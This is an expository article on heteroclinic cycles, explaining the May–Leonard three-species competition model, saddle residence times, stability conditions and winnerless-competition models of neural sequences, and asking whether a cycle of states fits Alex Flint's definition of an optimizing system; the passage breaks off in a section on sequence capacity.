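# Heteroclinic cycles, winnerless competition and chaotic itinerancy: can a sequence of states be a target?

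## Attractors, saddles and the convergence definition of optimization

A heteroclinic cycle is a closed chain of resting states in which a system that leaves one state moves to the next and eventually returns to the first. The standard example, from ecology, has three species. Species 2 can invade a habitat that species 1 fills and take it over. Species 3 then displaces species 2, species 1 displaces species 3, and the cycle repeats.

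Some strains of *Escherichia coli* compete in such a circle. They include producers of colicins, toxins that kill susceptible competitors. *Spatial structure*, a 2026 review of microbial ecology, describes the loop: producers kill sensitive strains, sensitive strains outgrow resistant ones because resistance slows growth, and resistant strains outcompete producers because they don't use resources to make the toxin. On an agar plate, producers kill the competitors around them and move into the empty space. In a well-mixed flask, competitors share the benefit of the killing, and producers rarely thrive while they are scarce.

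The Lotka–Volterra equations, the classical equations for competing species, leave out space. They give each species a growth rate that falls as its own numbers and its competitors' numbers rise. In *On the stabilizing effect of predators and competitors on ecological communities*, Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989) set out the only three outcomes for two species, borderline values aside: the two settle into a stable mixture, one of them always wins, or whichever has the head start wins. In each case the community comes to rest. With three species, each outcompeting the next in a circle, it need not. For some values of the rates all three persist, and for others the community draws ever closer to a circuit through three states, each with only one species present. Hofbauer and Sigmund meant their models as thought experiments, and they expected field evidence for such cycles to be extremely hard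 to get.

None of the three single-species states can be the target of such a system, because the community leaves each one as surely as it approaches it. The only remaining candidate is the circuit as a whole. Whether a circuit can be a target, as the bottom of a valley is for a rolling ball, depends on what we mean by a target. Stating the question precisely requires some terms from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change according to a fixed rule.

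### States, saddles and connections

A state of the community is a list of three densities, (x₁, x₂, x₃), and the state space is the part of three-dimensional space where no density is negative. The rule dx/dt = f(x) gives the speed and direction of change at each state, and the path the community follows is called a trajectory. An equilibrium is a state where f(x) = 0, so a community exactly at an equilibrium stays there. Species 1 alone, at the density its habitat supports, is an equilibrium because under these equations an absent species stays absent.

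The eigenvalues of an equilibrium determine whether small displacements from it grow or shrink. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, a small displacement d becomes d·e^(λt) after a time t, so it shrinks if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive. (Complex eigenvalues add a rotation, and the sign of the real part determines growth or decay.) In the three-species model, at the equilibrium where only species 1 is present, the eigenvalue in the direction of species 2 is the growth rate per head of a few newcomers of species 2. It is positive because species 2 can invade. The eigenvalue in the direction of species 3 is negative because a few newcomers of species 3 die out. The eigenvalue along species 1's own axis is also negative because a thinned or overcrowded population of species 1 returns to its usual density. An equilibrium like this, which attracts along some directions and repels along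 at least one, is a saddle.

Suppose, for example, that the eigenvalue is −2 for species 3 and +1 for species 2, and that species 1 starts near its full density, species 3 at 0.1 and species 2 at 0.001. Species 2 grows a hundredfold, to 0.1, in ln 100 ≈ 4.6 units of time, while species 3 falls from 0.1 to 0.00001. An observer who saw only the early part of this period would conclude that the community was settling down to species 1, although the growth of species 2 was already carrying it away from that state. If species 2 had started at 0.00001, it would have taken twice as long to reach 0.1.

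A saddle's stable manifold consists of the states whose trajectories converge to it, and its unstable manifold consists of the states on trajectories that lead away from it. For the saddle with species 1 alone, the stable manifold contains the states with species 1, with or without species 3, and no species 2. These states form a flat face of the state space, with area but no volume. Any trace of species 2 puts the community off this face, so the community eventually moves away from the saddle. The unstable manifold is a single curve through mixtures of species 1 and 2 that ends at species 2 alone.

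A trajectory of this kind, from one saddle to another, is a heteroclinic connection. Castro, Postlethwaite and Rucklidge (2025), in *Visibility of heteroclinic networks*, define a heteroclinic cycle as a finite set of equilibria ξ₁, …, ξₘ with connections γ₁, …, γₘ, where γⱼ(t) tends to ξⱼ as t → −∞ and to ξⱼ₊₁ as t → +∞, and ξₘ₊₁ = ξ₁. A system exactly on a connection would take infinitely long to reach the next saddle, so a trajectory that goes round repeatedly must run near the cycle, not on it.

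A limit cycle is a different sort of loop. It contains no equilibrium, and the system goes round it in a fixed period. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Limit Cycles* (2011) requires the closed curve to be isolated, meaning that no neighbouring trajectory is also closed. The cycle is stable if nearby trajectories spiral towards it from both sides. A pendulum clock follows a stable limit cycle. After a nudge, friction and the driving mechanism bring the swing back to its usual width. The clock may then run slightly ahead or behind, because the pendulum returns to the same cycle but not necessarily to the point it would have reached without the nudge.

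An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system approaches that attractor. When two species compete and their starting populations determine which one survives, each single-species state has its own basin, and the stable manifold of a saddle between those states separates the two basins.

### How strong a pull makes an attractor

An attractor, roughly, is a set of states that a system approaches from a surrounding range of starting states. Milnor observed in *On the Concept of Attractor* (1985) that mathematicians had used the word for some twenty years without agreeing on a precise definition. The strict standard is asymptotic stability. A set X is asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and every trajectory that starts close enough to X converges to it. Lyapunov stability means that trajectories that start near X stay near it: however tightly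 one draws a region U around X, trajectories that start close enough to X never leave U.

Neither condition implies the other, and Milnor gives a counterexample in each direction. In the first, a plane contains smaller and smaller circles around the origin. Points on the circles stay where they are, and points between them drift slightly outwards. A point that starts near the origin can never cross the next circle, so the origin is Lyapunov stable, but it attracts no other point. In the second, a point on a single circle moves at each step from the angle θ to θ + 1 − cos θ. The step is always forwards, except at θ = 0, where it has length zero, so every point eventually approaches 0. But a point that starts even slightly past 0, say at 0.1 radians, has to travel nearly the whole way round first, so 0 is not Lyapunov stable.

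Milnor's definition drops the stability requirement. A closed set A is a Milnor attractor if the starting states whose trajectories end up in A fill a positive volume, and if no strictly smaller closed set captures the same starting states, except for a set of zero volume. A trajectory ends up in A if A contains its limit set, the states that the trajectory keeps coming near, however late one looks. Arbitrarily small pushes may still drive a system away from a Milnor attractor. Because the definition doesn't require stability, every smooth system on a closed and bounded space has at least one such attractor, so the term can always be used to describe where most trajectories go.

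Heteroclinic cycles require both standards. For suitable rates, the three-species cycle is asymptotically stable in the space of non-negative densities, and a nearby community that contains all three species has the whole cycle as its limit set. If a species is missing from the start, the community comes to rest at one of the saddles. But a cycle that shares a saddle with another cycle can never be asymptotically stable, however strongly it attracts. Castro and colleagues explain that some trajectories near the shared saddle always move away from the cycle. Such a cycle may still be a Milnor attractor. The difference is hard to see in practice because cycles that are not asymptotically stable often look stable in computations, as Podvigina and Ashwin (2010) note in *On local attraction properties and a stability index for heteroclinic connections*.

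### Flint's definition of an optimizing system

So the three-species system has an attractor, and for suitable rates it is the cycle. Whether an attractor is also a target is a question about optimization. In a 2020 essay on that subject, Alex Flint considers what a computer program that solves an optimization problem has in common with a team of people building a house.

Flint defines optimization as robust convergence. An optimizing system tends to move into a small set of configurations, the target set, from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and it keeps moving towards the target set if disturbed on the way. The definition doesn't require a mind, or even separate parts of the system that optimize and are optimized. Flint treats the builders and their bricks as one physical system, and by the same reasoning one can ask whether three species that nobody steers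 are an optimizing system.

A ball in a valley is the simplest case that qualifies. The basin is every position in the valley, the target set is the bottom, and the ball still ends there if someone shoves it while it is rolling. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because moving one in mid-course changes the arrangement in which they all come to rest, so they do not tend toward any small set of arrangements. Flint's computing example, which behaves like the ball in the valley, is a program that computes the square root of two by starting from a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly stepping down the slope of (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the current guess while the program is running, it will still reach the same answer, given time. Most programs would crash or print nonsense if someone overwrote their data in mid-run.

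The condition that the target set be smaller than the basin excludes things that just stay as they are. A capped bottle keeps its water in, but Flint counts the configurations with the water inside as both the basin and the target set, so the system has no wider set of states to converge from. A water molecule placed outside the bottle also would not return to it.

Flint measures a system's robustness by how many dimensions one can push it along without spoiling its tendency, and by how hard one can push. The ball still reaches the bottom if its position or speed changes, but it would not if it were a cube. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system cope with a barrier across the slope as well. It also makes the system fragile in a new way, since a tiny change to the robot's memory can disable the robot.

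Such a change can instead give the robot a different goal. Flint uses the term "retargetability" for how easily a microscopic change turns a system into another optimizing system with a different target set. Systems that satisfy the definition of optimization vary in retargetability. A robot that moves a vase to a certain spot is highly retargetable, because altering a few memory cells changes the spot. The ball is barely retargetable, because moving the lowest point requires reshaping the valley. A tree is in between. It grows towards its full size even after someone cuts it off at the base, but making it grow leaves of another shape would require editing the genes in all of its cells.

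The tree also shows that a target set can have many members. Full-grown trees branch differently, and cutting off a limb changes which of these forms the tree will reach but not its tendency to reach one of them. Once the tree is in the target set, it more or less stays there. The ball and the program's estimate also stay in their target sets.

Flint's definition does not require a system to stay in one state. The essay equates the target set with an attractor in dynamical systems theory. An attractor that consists of one point is a target set with one element, and a limit cycle is a system that loops stably through a sequence of states, all of them in the target set. Flint's example of a limit cycle is a satellite in orbit, but this is a slip. Earlier, the essay uses a satellite as an example of a system that does not optimize, because a push moves it into a different orbit and it has no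 tendency to return.

The earlier verdict is right. Without friction, nothing removes the energy that a push adds, so the satellite stays in its new orbit. Other closed orbits surround each closed orbit, which MIT OpenCourseWare's definition rules out. According to MathWorld, conservative systems, which lose no energy, have no attractors. Milnor's broader definition allows some, but frictionless motion preserves volume in state space, so the states outside such an attractor that converge to it have zero total volume. The attractor therefore fails Flint's condition that the basin be the larger set. The ball would fail in the same way in a frictionless valley, because it would roll back and forth forever. Air drag would not make the satellite's orbit an attractor, because the satellite would spiral down to the ground. Flint's claim about limit cycles holds if the pendulum clock replaces the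 satellite as the example.

A target set, then, may be a loop that the system goes round forever. The three-species cycle is also a loop, but an odder one, because its saddles are equilibria. The community would stay at a saddle forever if it landed exactly on it, and it does stay near each one for a long time, until the next species, present in traces all along, grows and drives it away. Some heteroclinic cycles are attractors only in Milnor's sense, and Flint's definition requires that the tendency toward the target persist when the system is perturbed. Can a set of states be a target if the system doesn't remain in any of them?

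## How a heteroclinic cycle works: three species that displace one another

Whether a cycle of states can be a target depends partly on how a system moves around it, and a model of three competing species is simple enough to follow numerically. May and Leonard published the model in 1975 in *Nonlinear Aspects of Competition Between Three Species*. They found that the Lotka–Volterra equations for three competitors have solutions in which the populations oscillate within fixed bounds, but each cycle takes longer than the one before. They offered the result to biologists as a caricature that showed how complicated the behavior of very simple population equations can become. Pikovsky and Nepomnyashchy (2022), in *Chaos in Coupled Heteroclinic Cycles and its Piecewise-Constant Representation*, call May and Leonard's model the canonical model of a heteroclinic cycle.

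With 1.3 and 0.8 as its two coefficients, the model is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(1 − xᵢ − 1.3xᵢ₊₁ − 0.8xᵢ₊₂),

where the species stand in a circle, so that species 1 comes after species 3. A species living alone settles at a density of 1. One unit of time is the time in which a few individuals in an empty habitat multiply by e, about 2.7. The coefficients compare competitors with a species' own kind: one individual of species 2 holds back species 1 as much as 1.3 individuals of species 1 would, and one individual of species 3 only as much as 0.8.

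Suppose species 1 fills the habitat, so x₁ = 1, and the other two are present only in traces. The equation for species 2 is dx₂/dt = x₂(1 − x₂ − 1.3x₃ − 0.8x₁). The terms in x₂ and x₃ inside the bracket are negligible, so species 2 grows at a rate of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 per head. In the equation for species 3, the coefficient of x₁ is 1.3, so species 3 declines, at a rate of 1 − 1.3 = −0.3 per head. After a small disturbance, species 1 returns to its full density at a rate of 1.

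Only species 2 can therefore displace species 1. The equations have the same form for every species, so species 3 displaces species 2, and species 1 displaces species 3. The stability ratio, which is the contraction rate at each saddle divided by the expansion rate, is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. It determines whether the community approaches the cycle and how the timing changes from round to round.

### How long the community stays at each saddle

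Sorin, Zaks and Nepomnyashchy (2026), in *Seasonal Forcing in Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Dynamics*, calculate the passage times for a closely related model, and their argument also applies to this one. They divide a round into three stays near saddles, where only one species is common, and three hand-overs, where two are common.

Take a small threshold density h, say 0.1, and count the community as near saddle 1 while species 2 and species 3 are both below h. The stay begins when species 3, which dominated before, drops through h. At that moment species 2 has some much lower density u. It grows as u·e^(0.2t), and the stay ends when it reaches h. The residence time is therefore

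T = ln(h/u)/0.2.

Meanwhile species 3 shrinks from h to h·e^(−0.3T). Putting in the value of T turns this into h·(u/h)^1.5. The exponent is the stability ratio.

During the hand-over that follows, species 2 rises from h to nearly 1 and species 1 falls from nearly 1 to h. With h = 0.1 this takes about 18 units of time, and it takes about as long on every round because the community always follows nearly the same connection. Species 3 stays very rare throughout and changes by a roughly fixed factor. If we ignore that factor, the community arrives at saddle 2 with its next species, species 3, at h·(u/h)^1.5. So if the next species enters one stay at a fraction r of the threshold, the species after it enters the following stay at the fraction r^1.5, and that stay lasts 1.5 times as long.

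If species 2 enters at one thousandth of the threshold, its growth takes ln(1000)/0.2 = 34.5 units of time. The next stays follow from the rule:

| Dominant species | Next species | Its density on entry, as a fraction of the threshold | Residence time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/1,000 | 34.5 |
| 2 | 3 | about 1/32,000 | 51.8 |
| 3 | 1 | about 1/5,600,000 | 77.7 |
| 1 | 2 | about 1/13,000,000,000 | 116.6 |

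The factor left out of the rule lengthens each stay by a few units of time, but the ratio between successive stays still approaches 1.5. Each round eventually takes about 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 times as long as the previous one.

Nothing in the equations slows down. The growth rate at every saddle is 0.2 in the hundredth round as in the first. The stays lengthen because each round leaves the waiting species rarer than it was, and exponential growth needs time in proportion to the logarithm of the distance it has to cover. Since no species ever reaches zero, the community always leaves in the end, but there is no upper limit to how long it may stay. (By the fourth stay the waiting species is so rare that most real populations would not contain a single individual of it, a difficulty that belongs with finite populations.)

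A community on a limit cycle would behave differently, although a short record of its populations might look much the same. A nudge puts a system on a limit cycle only slightly ahead or behind, as with the pendulum clock. The three-species community has no fixed period, and its timing is extremely sensitive to nudges. Suppose someone adds a few individuals of species 2 at the start of the fourth stay, bringing it up to one millionth of the threshold. Species 2 then takes ln(1,000,000)/0.2 = 69.1 units to reach the threshold, so the stay ends more than 47 units early instead of lasting 116.6. The order does not change, because only species 2 can grow near saddle 1.

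Because the stays keep getting longer, the community also has no long-run average composition. Each stay, when it ends, makes up about a third of all the time since the start, however late it comes. The share of time with species 1 dominant rises to about 47 per cent by the end of each of its stays and falls to about 21 per cent before the next one begins, and these swings continue indefinitely. On a limit cycle, the share eventually settles to a fixed figure.

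### When the cycle attracts

The passage rule also gives the condition for the cycle to be an attractor. A fraction below 1 becomes smaller when raised to the power 1.5, so each passage brings the community closer to the connections, where the third species is absent. If α is the larger coefficient and β the smaller, the stability ratio is (α − 1)/(1 − β), which exceeds 1 exactly when α + β is greater than 2. Here the sum is 2.1, just above that threshold.

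Lowering α from 1.3 to 1.1 reduces α + β to 1.9. The order of displacement and the three connections are unchanged, but the ratio falls to 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. A first stay of 34.5 units is now followed by one of about 17, and the third species becomes more common with each displacement. The cycle still exists, but it repels nearby states, and the community spirals in to a mixture in which all three species have density 1/(1 + α + β), or about 0.34. With the original coefficients, this density is 0.32, but the mixture is unstable. A community that starts close to it swings with a period of about 45 units at first, and the swings widen until the long stays begin.

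Sorin and colleagues show that when α + β is exactly 2, the total density x₁ + x₂ + x₃ settles at 1 and the quantity x₁x₂x₃/(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)³ keeps its starting value. Each value corresponds to a different closed orbit. For α = 2 and β = 0, the period grows from about 10.9 near the balanced mixture towards infinity near the heteroclinic cycle. The closed orbits lie side by side, so none of them is a limit cycle and none attracts nearby states. When α + β is above 2, the same quantity falls towards zero from every mixture of the three species except one in exactly equal parts. The heteroclinic cycle's basin of attraction is therefore nearly the whole state space.

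The switch at 2 is sudden only when the species are alike. Sorin and colleagues also study a model that removes the weaker of the two interactions and gives species 1 a growth rate of γ, while the others keep a rate of 1. With γ = 0.5, the community settles to a stable mixture if α is below about 2.24 and approaches the heteroclinic cycle if α is above about 2.38. In between, it follows a limit cycle, which has a long period near the upper boundary. According to *Stabilisation of long-period periodic orbits using time-delayed feedback control* (2008), a long-period orbit like this generically appears or disappears where contraction and expansion around a heteroclinic cycle balance.

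Saddles in this second model have different stability ratios, and no one of them decides the outcome. One passage raises the small fraction to the power of the first ratio, the next passage raises the result to the power of the second, and so on, so over a whole round the exponents multiply. With γ = 0.5 and α = 2.5, the rates at the three saddles are as follows:

| Species present | Growth rate of the next species | Decay rate of the displaced species | Stability ratio |
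|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The product is 1.5, so the cycle attracts, even though every passage of saddle 1 carries the community further from the cycle. The contraction rate in this product is the rate at which the species just displaced decays. Sorin and colleagues describe the condition as a product of each saddle's weakest contraction, but their derivation uses the decay rates in the table, and the two versions can give different results. At saddle 2, the weakest contraction is the return of species 2 to its full density, at a rate of 1. Using the weakest rate at every saddle would give a product of 0.5 and wrongly class the cycle as repelling.

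Krupa and Melbourne (1995), in *Asymptotic Stability of Heteroclinic Cycles in Systems with Symmetry*, generalized the product rule to a condition that is sufficient for asymptotic stability, and gave algebraic tests for when it is also necessary. Cycles in three dimensions always pass these tests, but some in four dimensions fail them and can be asymptotically stable without meeting the condition. In their 2004 sequel, they gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a larger class of cycles, including all so-called simple cycles in four dimensions.

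The extra difficulty comes from having more than one rare species to track. With three species, only the small density of the next species has to be followed from saddle to saddle. With four, two species are rare during each stay near a saddle, and the density at which either begins the next stay can depend on the current densities of both. The logarithms of the densities are then multiplied by a matrix at each step, and the matrices for a whole round must be combined to determine whether the cycle attracts. For one family of cycles, in any number of dimensions, Postlethwaite and Dawes (2009) found the exact condition for attraction and showed that a single periodic orbit appears when the cycle's stability changes. This family has the essential features of the Lotka–Volterra models of neural decision-making.

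### Why the connections don't break

In most systems, a connection between two saddles would be a coincidence. In three dimensions, it requires the curve that leaves saddle 1 to lie entirely within the stable manifold of saddle 2, which is a surface. A slight change to the rule would normally move the curve off this surface, and it would then pass close to saddle 2 without reaching it.

The three-species model avoids this because every term in the equation for a species contains that species' own density, so an absent species stays absent. A trajectory that starts in the face without species 3 therefore never leaves it. Within that face, the equilibrium with species 2 alone is stable rather than a saddle, because it repels only in the direction of species 3. The community converges to it from all nearby mixtures of species 1 and 2. If the coefficients change a little, the curve from saddle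 1 bends a little within the face but still runs into the same equilibrium.

The cycle doesn't require precisely chosen numbers. In Hofbauer and Sigmund's general version, each species has its own growth rate and its own pair of coefficients, nine numbers in all. The three connections exist whenever every smaller coefficient lies between 0 and 1 and every larger one exceeds 1. Mathematicians call a cycle robust if it survives all small changes to the rule that respect some constraint. Here the constraint is that an absent species stays absent.

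Robustness in this sense means only that the connections persist. Changes that respect the constraint can still completely alter the community's long-run behaviour. Three Lotka–Volterra competitors with constant coefficients can never behave chaotically. But Sorin and colleagues let the growth rates and coefficients alternate between summer and winter values, which still keeps absent species absent. They found chaotic oscillations and cycles lasting several years, as well as approaches to the heteroclinic cycle.

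Symmetry can have the same effect as the absence of a species. Guckenheimer and Holmes published the standard example in 1988. It came from the physics of heated fluids (Postlethwaite and Dawes, 2006). A shallow layer of fluid heated from below overturns in parallel rolls. If the layer also rotates fast enough, a set of rolls becomes unstable and gives way to another set at an angle to it, which then gives way too. Busse and Heikes had described this succession with three quantities, the strengths of the three sets of rolls.

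Reversing the sign of one of these amplitudes only shifts the rolls sideways, so the equations must stay the same. If the amplitude is zero, the reversal also leaves the state unchanged. Every later state must then be unchanged by the reversal too, so the amplitude stays at zero. A trajectory that starts in a plane where one set of rolls is missing therefore stays in that plane, just as trajectories stay on the faces of the ecological model. Replacing each amplitude by its square turns the equations of Guckenheimer and Holmes into those of May and Leonard.

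Lasers provide a recent physical example. A ring laser with a modulator inside it can carry a train of short light pulses, and each opening of the modulator creates a slot that one pulse can fill. Koch, Gallemí and colleagues (2026) modelled a ring with four slots in *Discrete time crystals and heteroclinic switching in actively mode-locked semiconductor lasers*. When the modulator runs slightly too fast for the ring, pulses can suppress their neighbours by using up the amplification they need, and stable patterns appear with a pulse in every second slot or in only one of the four.

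A pattern with pulses in the odd slots is equivalent by symmetry to one with pulses in the even slots. Koch and colleagues report a regime in which heteroclinic cycles link such equivalent patterns, so the system switches between them and none of them is permanent. An earlier experiment had shown pulse trains with these regular gaps, in a ring whose round trip took more than a hundred times as long as in the model. The switching is a result of the model and its numerical analysis.

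### What replaces a broken cycle

Even a few individuals of each species arriving steadily from elsewhere are enough to remove the protection. An absent species then no longer stays absent, so the faces no longer confine any trajectory. The saddle-to-saddle connections disappear, although the sequence usually survives in a different form.

The passage rule shows why. Immigration keeps the rare species above a minimum density, and the simplest way to represent this is to add a constant a to the next species' fraction at the start of each stay. *Phase Resetting in an Asymptotically Phaseless System* (2011) analyses a model of this kind with four saddles. For the three species, the rule r → r^1.5 becomes r → r^1.5 + a. With a at one millionth and the same starting fraction of one thousandth, the residence times are 34.5, 51.7, 68.2 and 69.1, and they then remain at 69.1. The first two stays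 are almost the same as on the intact cycle. After that, immigration rather than the decay of the displaced species determines how rare the next species is when its turn comes.

The community now follows a limit cycle with a period of about 260 units, including the hand-overs. It returns to this cycle very fast. Near r = a, a small error in r shrinks to about 0.15 per cent of its size in one passage. Making the immigration a thousand times weaker adds another 34.5 units to each stay, so the period grows without limit as immigration approaches zero. Random noise also stops the stays from lengthening, though it makes the length of each stay random.

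Bolelli, Greco and Prandi (2026), in *Modeling sequential cognitive states via population-level cortical dynamics*, proved that this outcome holds for a wide range of changes to a three-dimensional cycle. Their theorem requires every saddle in the original cycle to have a stability ratio above 1, and it places some conditions on the directions in which the connections enter and leave the saddles. The new rule must be close to the old one in both its values and its slopes. After the change, the trajectory that leaves each saddle must pass the next one on the side from which it can continue around the cycle. Under these conditions, a narrow tube around the old cycle contains exactly one periodic orbit, and every trajectory that enters the tube converges to it. The orbit's period tends to infinity as the change to the rule shrinks to zero.

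In the proof, Bolelli and colleagues place a small rectangular window across the flow just before each saddle. By the passage rule, passing a saddle raises small distances to a power above 1, which shrinks them so strongly that all the trajectories through one window arrive well inside the next, at most half as far apart as they were. A full round therefore maps the first window onto a smaller region inside itself. A map that shrinks distances this way has exactly one point that returns to where it started, and the trajectory through that point is the periodic orbit.

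Their result for Lotka–Volterra systems covers the model with coefficients 1.3 and 0.8. It replaces the condition about sides, which is hard to check, with a simple requirement that the new rule give a species a positive rate of increase wherever that species is absent. Weak immigration of all three species meets this requirement. A harvest that removed the same fixed number of each species per unit of time would instead drive the rare species to extinction and stop the rotation. More generally, Bolelli and colleagues warn that when a condition about sides or directions fails, long-period orbits may appear or vanish, or there may be several. They also announce a companion proof that works in any number of dimensions and requires only that the product of the ratios exceed 1.

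In a numerical experiment, they trained a small artificial neural network to imitate a three-species system of the same type, with a growth rate of 0.7 and a decay rate of 0.95 at every saddle. They wanted equations that could be read as interacting populations of nerve cells. Part of the training rewarded the network for pushing the state inward where a species was absent. In the original system, the stays near each saddle kept lengthening. The network visited the three states in the same order but settled into a rhythm with a period of about 17.7. When the growth rate at one saddle was 0.3, the network stayed there longer and the period was about 22. The training does not guarantee that the network satisfies the theorem's hypotheses, so the runs illustrate the theorem but don't test it.

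Flint's definition of an optimizing system mentions only one of the two kinds of disturbance, a push to the state that leaves the rule unchanged. After almost any single push that leaves all three species present, the community goes back to approaching the heteroclinic cycle. But a permanent change to the rule, even a tiny one, can abolish that cycle and leave a limit cycle that visits nearly the same states in the same order. An observer who recorded only the order of the species would notice no difference. One who also timed the stays would have to keep timing until the stays either stopped lengthening or became longer than the suspected immigration would allow.

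Immigration can produce chaos as well as a regular rhythm. Pikovsky and Nepomnyashchy coupled two habitats, each with its own attracting heteroclinic cycle, by letting individuals of every species pass between them. The species displace one another in the order 1, 2, 3 in one habitat and 1, 3, 2 in the other, so the two communities can never fully synchronise. When the coupling strength is above about 0.004, the combined system follows a stable periodic orbit. Below about 0.0003, its behaviour is mostly chaotic, but periodic at some coupling strengths. The theorem of Bolelli and colleagues does not apply here because the combined system has six dimensions and starts from two separate cycles.

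## Winnerless competition as a model of neural sequences

The equations for competing species can also describe groups of neurons, with firing rates replacing population densities and inhibition replacing competition. Rabinovich, Volkovskii and colleagues (2001), in *Dynamical Encoding by Networks of Competing Neuron Groups*, proposed that nervous systems use such dynamics to represent some stimuli. In their model, each stimulus activates neurons in a particular order because the network moves along heteroclinic connections from one saddle to the next. They called this winnerless competition because every temporary winner gives way to another.

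The idea came from studies of smell in insects and fish. *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* reports that in the locust, about 90,000 receptor neurons in the antenna feed the antennal lobe, a small network of about 800 projection neurons, which carry the output, and about 300 inhibitory neurons, which act only locally. Patel, Rangan and Cai (2013) explain in *Coding of odors by temporal binding within a model network* that the set of projection neurons activated by an odour keeps changing, in a progression specific to that odour. According to *Sensory Coding with Dynamically Competitive Networks*, these progressions are very hard to predict, yet the same odour reliably produces the same one. A model therefore has to be sensitive to the stimulus but insensitive to noise.

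### How a stimulus selects a sequence

Afraimovich, Rabinovich and Varona (2002), in *Heteroclinic Contours in Neural Ensembles and the Winnerless Competition Principle*, write the model as

daᵢ/dt = aᵢ(σ − Σⱼ ρᵢⱼaⱼ + Hᵢ) + Sᵢ,

where aᵢ is the firing rate of neuron i (or of a group of neurons), ρᵢⱼ is the strength with which neuron j inhibits neuron i, and ρᵢᵢ = 1. Hᵢ is input from other parts of the nervous system and Sᵢ is direct input from the senses. The value of σ is −1 without a stimulus, so that all activity dies away, and +1 when the stimulus reaches the neuron. With σ = 1 and no other input, this is the Lotka–Volterra model again, with N competitors and a separate coefficient for every ordered pair.

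Projection neurons inhibit one another through local inhibitory neurons, which usually receive sensory input too, so a stimulus can change the coefficients ρᵢⱼ. If one odour sets ρ₂₁, ρ₃₂ and ρ₁₃ to 0.8 and the other three coefficients to 1.3, as in the three-species model, the neurons fire in the order 1, 2, 3. A second odour that swaps the two values produces the order 1, 3, 2.

The order of the sequence depends on whether each coefficient is above or below 1. If noise or wear moves a coefficient from 0.8 to 0.85, the timing changes but the order doesn't. A stimulus that moves a coefficient across 1 changes which neuron can take over. The order is therefore robust to small disturbances but sensitive to the stimulus, although the wiring must ensure that two similar odours with different sequences push some coefficient to opposite sides of 1. Afraimovich and colleagues mention learning as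 a possible source of this dependence on the stimulus, but they assume the dependence in their equations.

Winnerless competition requires asymmetric inhibition. If ρᵢⱼ = ρⱼᵢ for every pair of neurons, the system has a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases as the system evolves, and every trajectory ends at an equilibrium. For example, if all pairs have the same inhibition strength ρ, all N neurons remain active when ρ is below 1, and one neuron silences the rest when ρ is above 1.

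### Conditions for a reliable sequence

Afraimovich and colleagues give conditions for N neurons to take turns in the order 1, 2, …, N and then start again. They state these conditions in terms of growth rates at the saddles. Saddle i is the state in which neuron i fires alone at a rate of 1, and a trace of activity in neuron k has a growth rate of 1 − ρₖᵢ there.

Exactly one neuron must be able to take over at each saddle. This requires ρᵢ₊₁,ᵢ < 1 for the next neuron and ρₖᵢ > 1 for all the others. These inequalities also guarantee the connection from saddle i to saddle i + 1, as in the three-species case.

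Two further conditions concern the fading neurons. The first, ρᵢ,ᵢ₊₁ < 2, makes the neuron that has just lost its dominance decay more slowly than the new leader settles to its full activity, which happens at rate 1. The second, ρₖ,ᵢ₊₁ > ρᵢ,ᵢ₊₁, makes the other silent neurons decay faster than the displaced one. The displaced neuron's decay is then the slowest at each saddle, and one number is enough to describe how closely a trajectory passes. (This did not hold at every saddle of the three-species model with unequal growth rates.) Afraimovich and colleagues impose the second condition to shorten the calculation, and their result does not depend on it.

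The last condition is the product rule. The stability ratio at saddle i is

νᵢ = (ρᵢ₋₁,ᵢ − 1)/(1 − ρᵢ₊₁,ᵢ),

and the product round the cycle must again exceed 1. The printed formula for a single saddle takes its decay rate from the following saddle instead, but the product is the same. When all the conditions hold, every trajectory that starts close to the cycle with all N neurons active converges to it.

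A neural response to a smell can run once along a chain of saddles instead of repeating in a cycle. Afraimovich, Zhigulin and Rabinovich (2004), in *On the origin of reproducible sequential activity in neural circuits*, introduced the stable heteroclinic sequence to model such responses. They state that it is not an attractor. Trajectories gather around the chain, follow it and leave it at the end, so a process can be highly reproducible without converging to the sequence it reproduces.

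*Transient Cognitive Dynamics, Metastability, and Decision Making* (Rabinovich, Huerta and colleagues, 2008) gives the conditions for such a chain. Each saddle must have a single unstable direction, with one branch leading to the next saddle, and the stability ratio must exceed 1 at every saddle, not only on average. Here the numerator of the ratio is the weakest contraction rate in any stable direction. Under these conditions, a trajectory that starts close enough to the first saddle stays near the chain until it reaches the last.

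A trajectory can follow a finite chain without ratios above 1 if it starts close enough, but the required distance can be tiny. By the passage rule, ten saddles with a ratio of 0.8 turn a small starting distance r, measured as a fraction of the threshold, into r^0.107, ignoring constant factors. To finish at less than a hundredth of the threshold distance, the trajectory would have to start at less than a billionth of a billionth of it. With a ratio of 1.2 at every saddle, the trajectory finishes closer to the chain than it started.

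The chain relies on exact connections, which small changes to the equations can break. Rabinovich and colleagues therefore define a stable heteroclinic channel, which doesn't need them. They place a small ball around each saddle and a narrow tube around the curve that leaves it. The system has a channel if all trajectories from some open set of starting states stay inside the balls and tubes and visit the balls in order. The curve that leaves one saddle only has to pass close to the next, on the side from which the route continues. The proof starts with how closely a trajectory must approach the last saddle and works backwards to how closely it must pass each earlier one. If a system has a channel, so does any system whose equations are close enough to its own in both values and slopes. The theorem of Bolelli and colleagues, which has a similar condition on the side where the curve passes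 each saddle, gives a periodic orbit when the chain closes.

In a simulation of 20 competing groups, Rabinovich and colleagues started ten runs from different random states. After a short initial stretch, the runs matched in both the order of the groups and the intervals between switches. This tests whether the later sequence depends on the starting state. In a separate test, the 2004 work on heteroclinic sequences reports simulations in which the order stayed the same despite noise during the run.

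### How many sequences N neurons can represent

*Dynamical Encoding by Networks of Competing Neuron Groups* (2001) estimates the capacity of a network of N neurons at about e(N − 1)!, where e ≈ 2.718 and (N − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N − 1.

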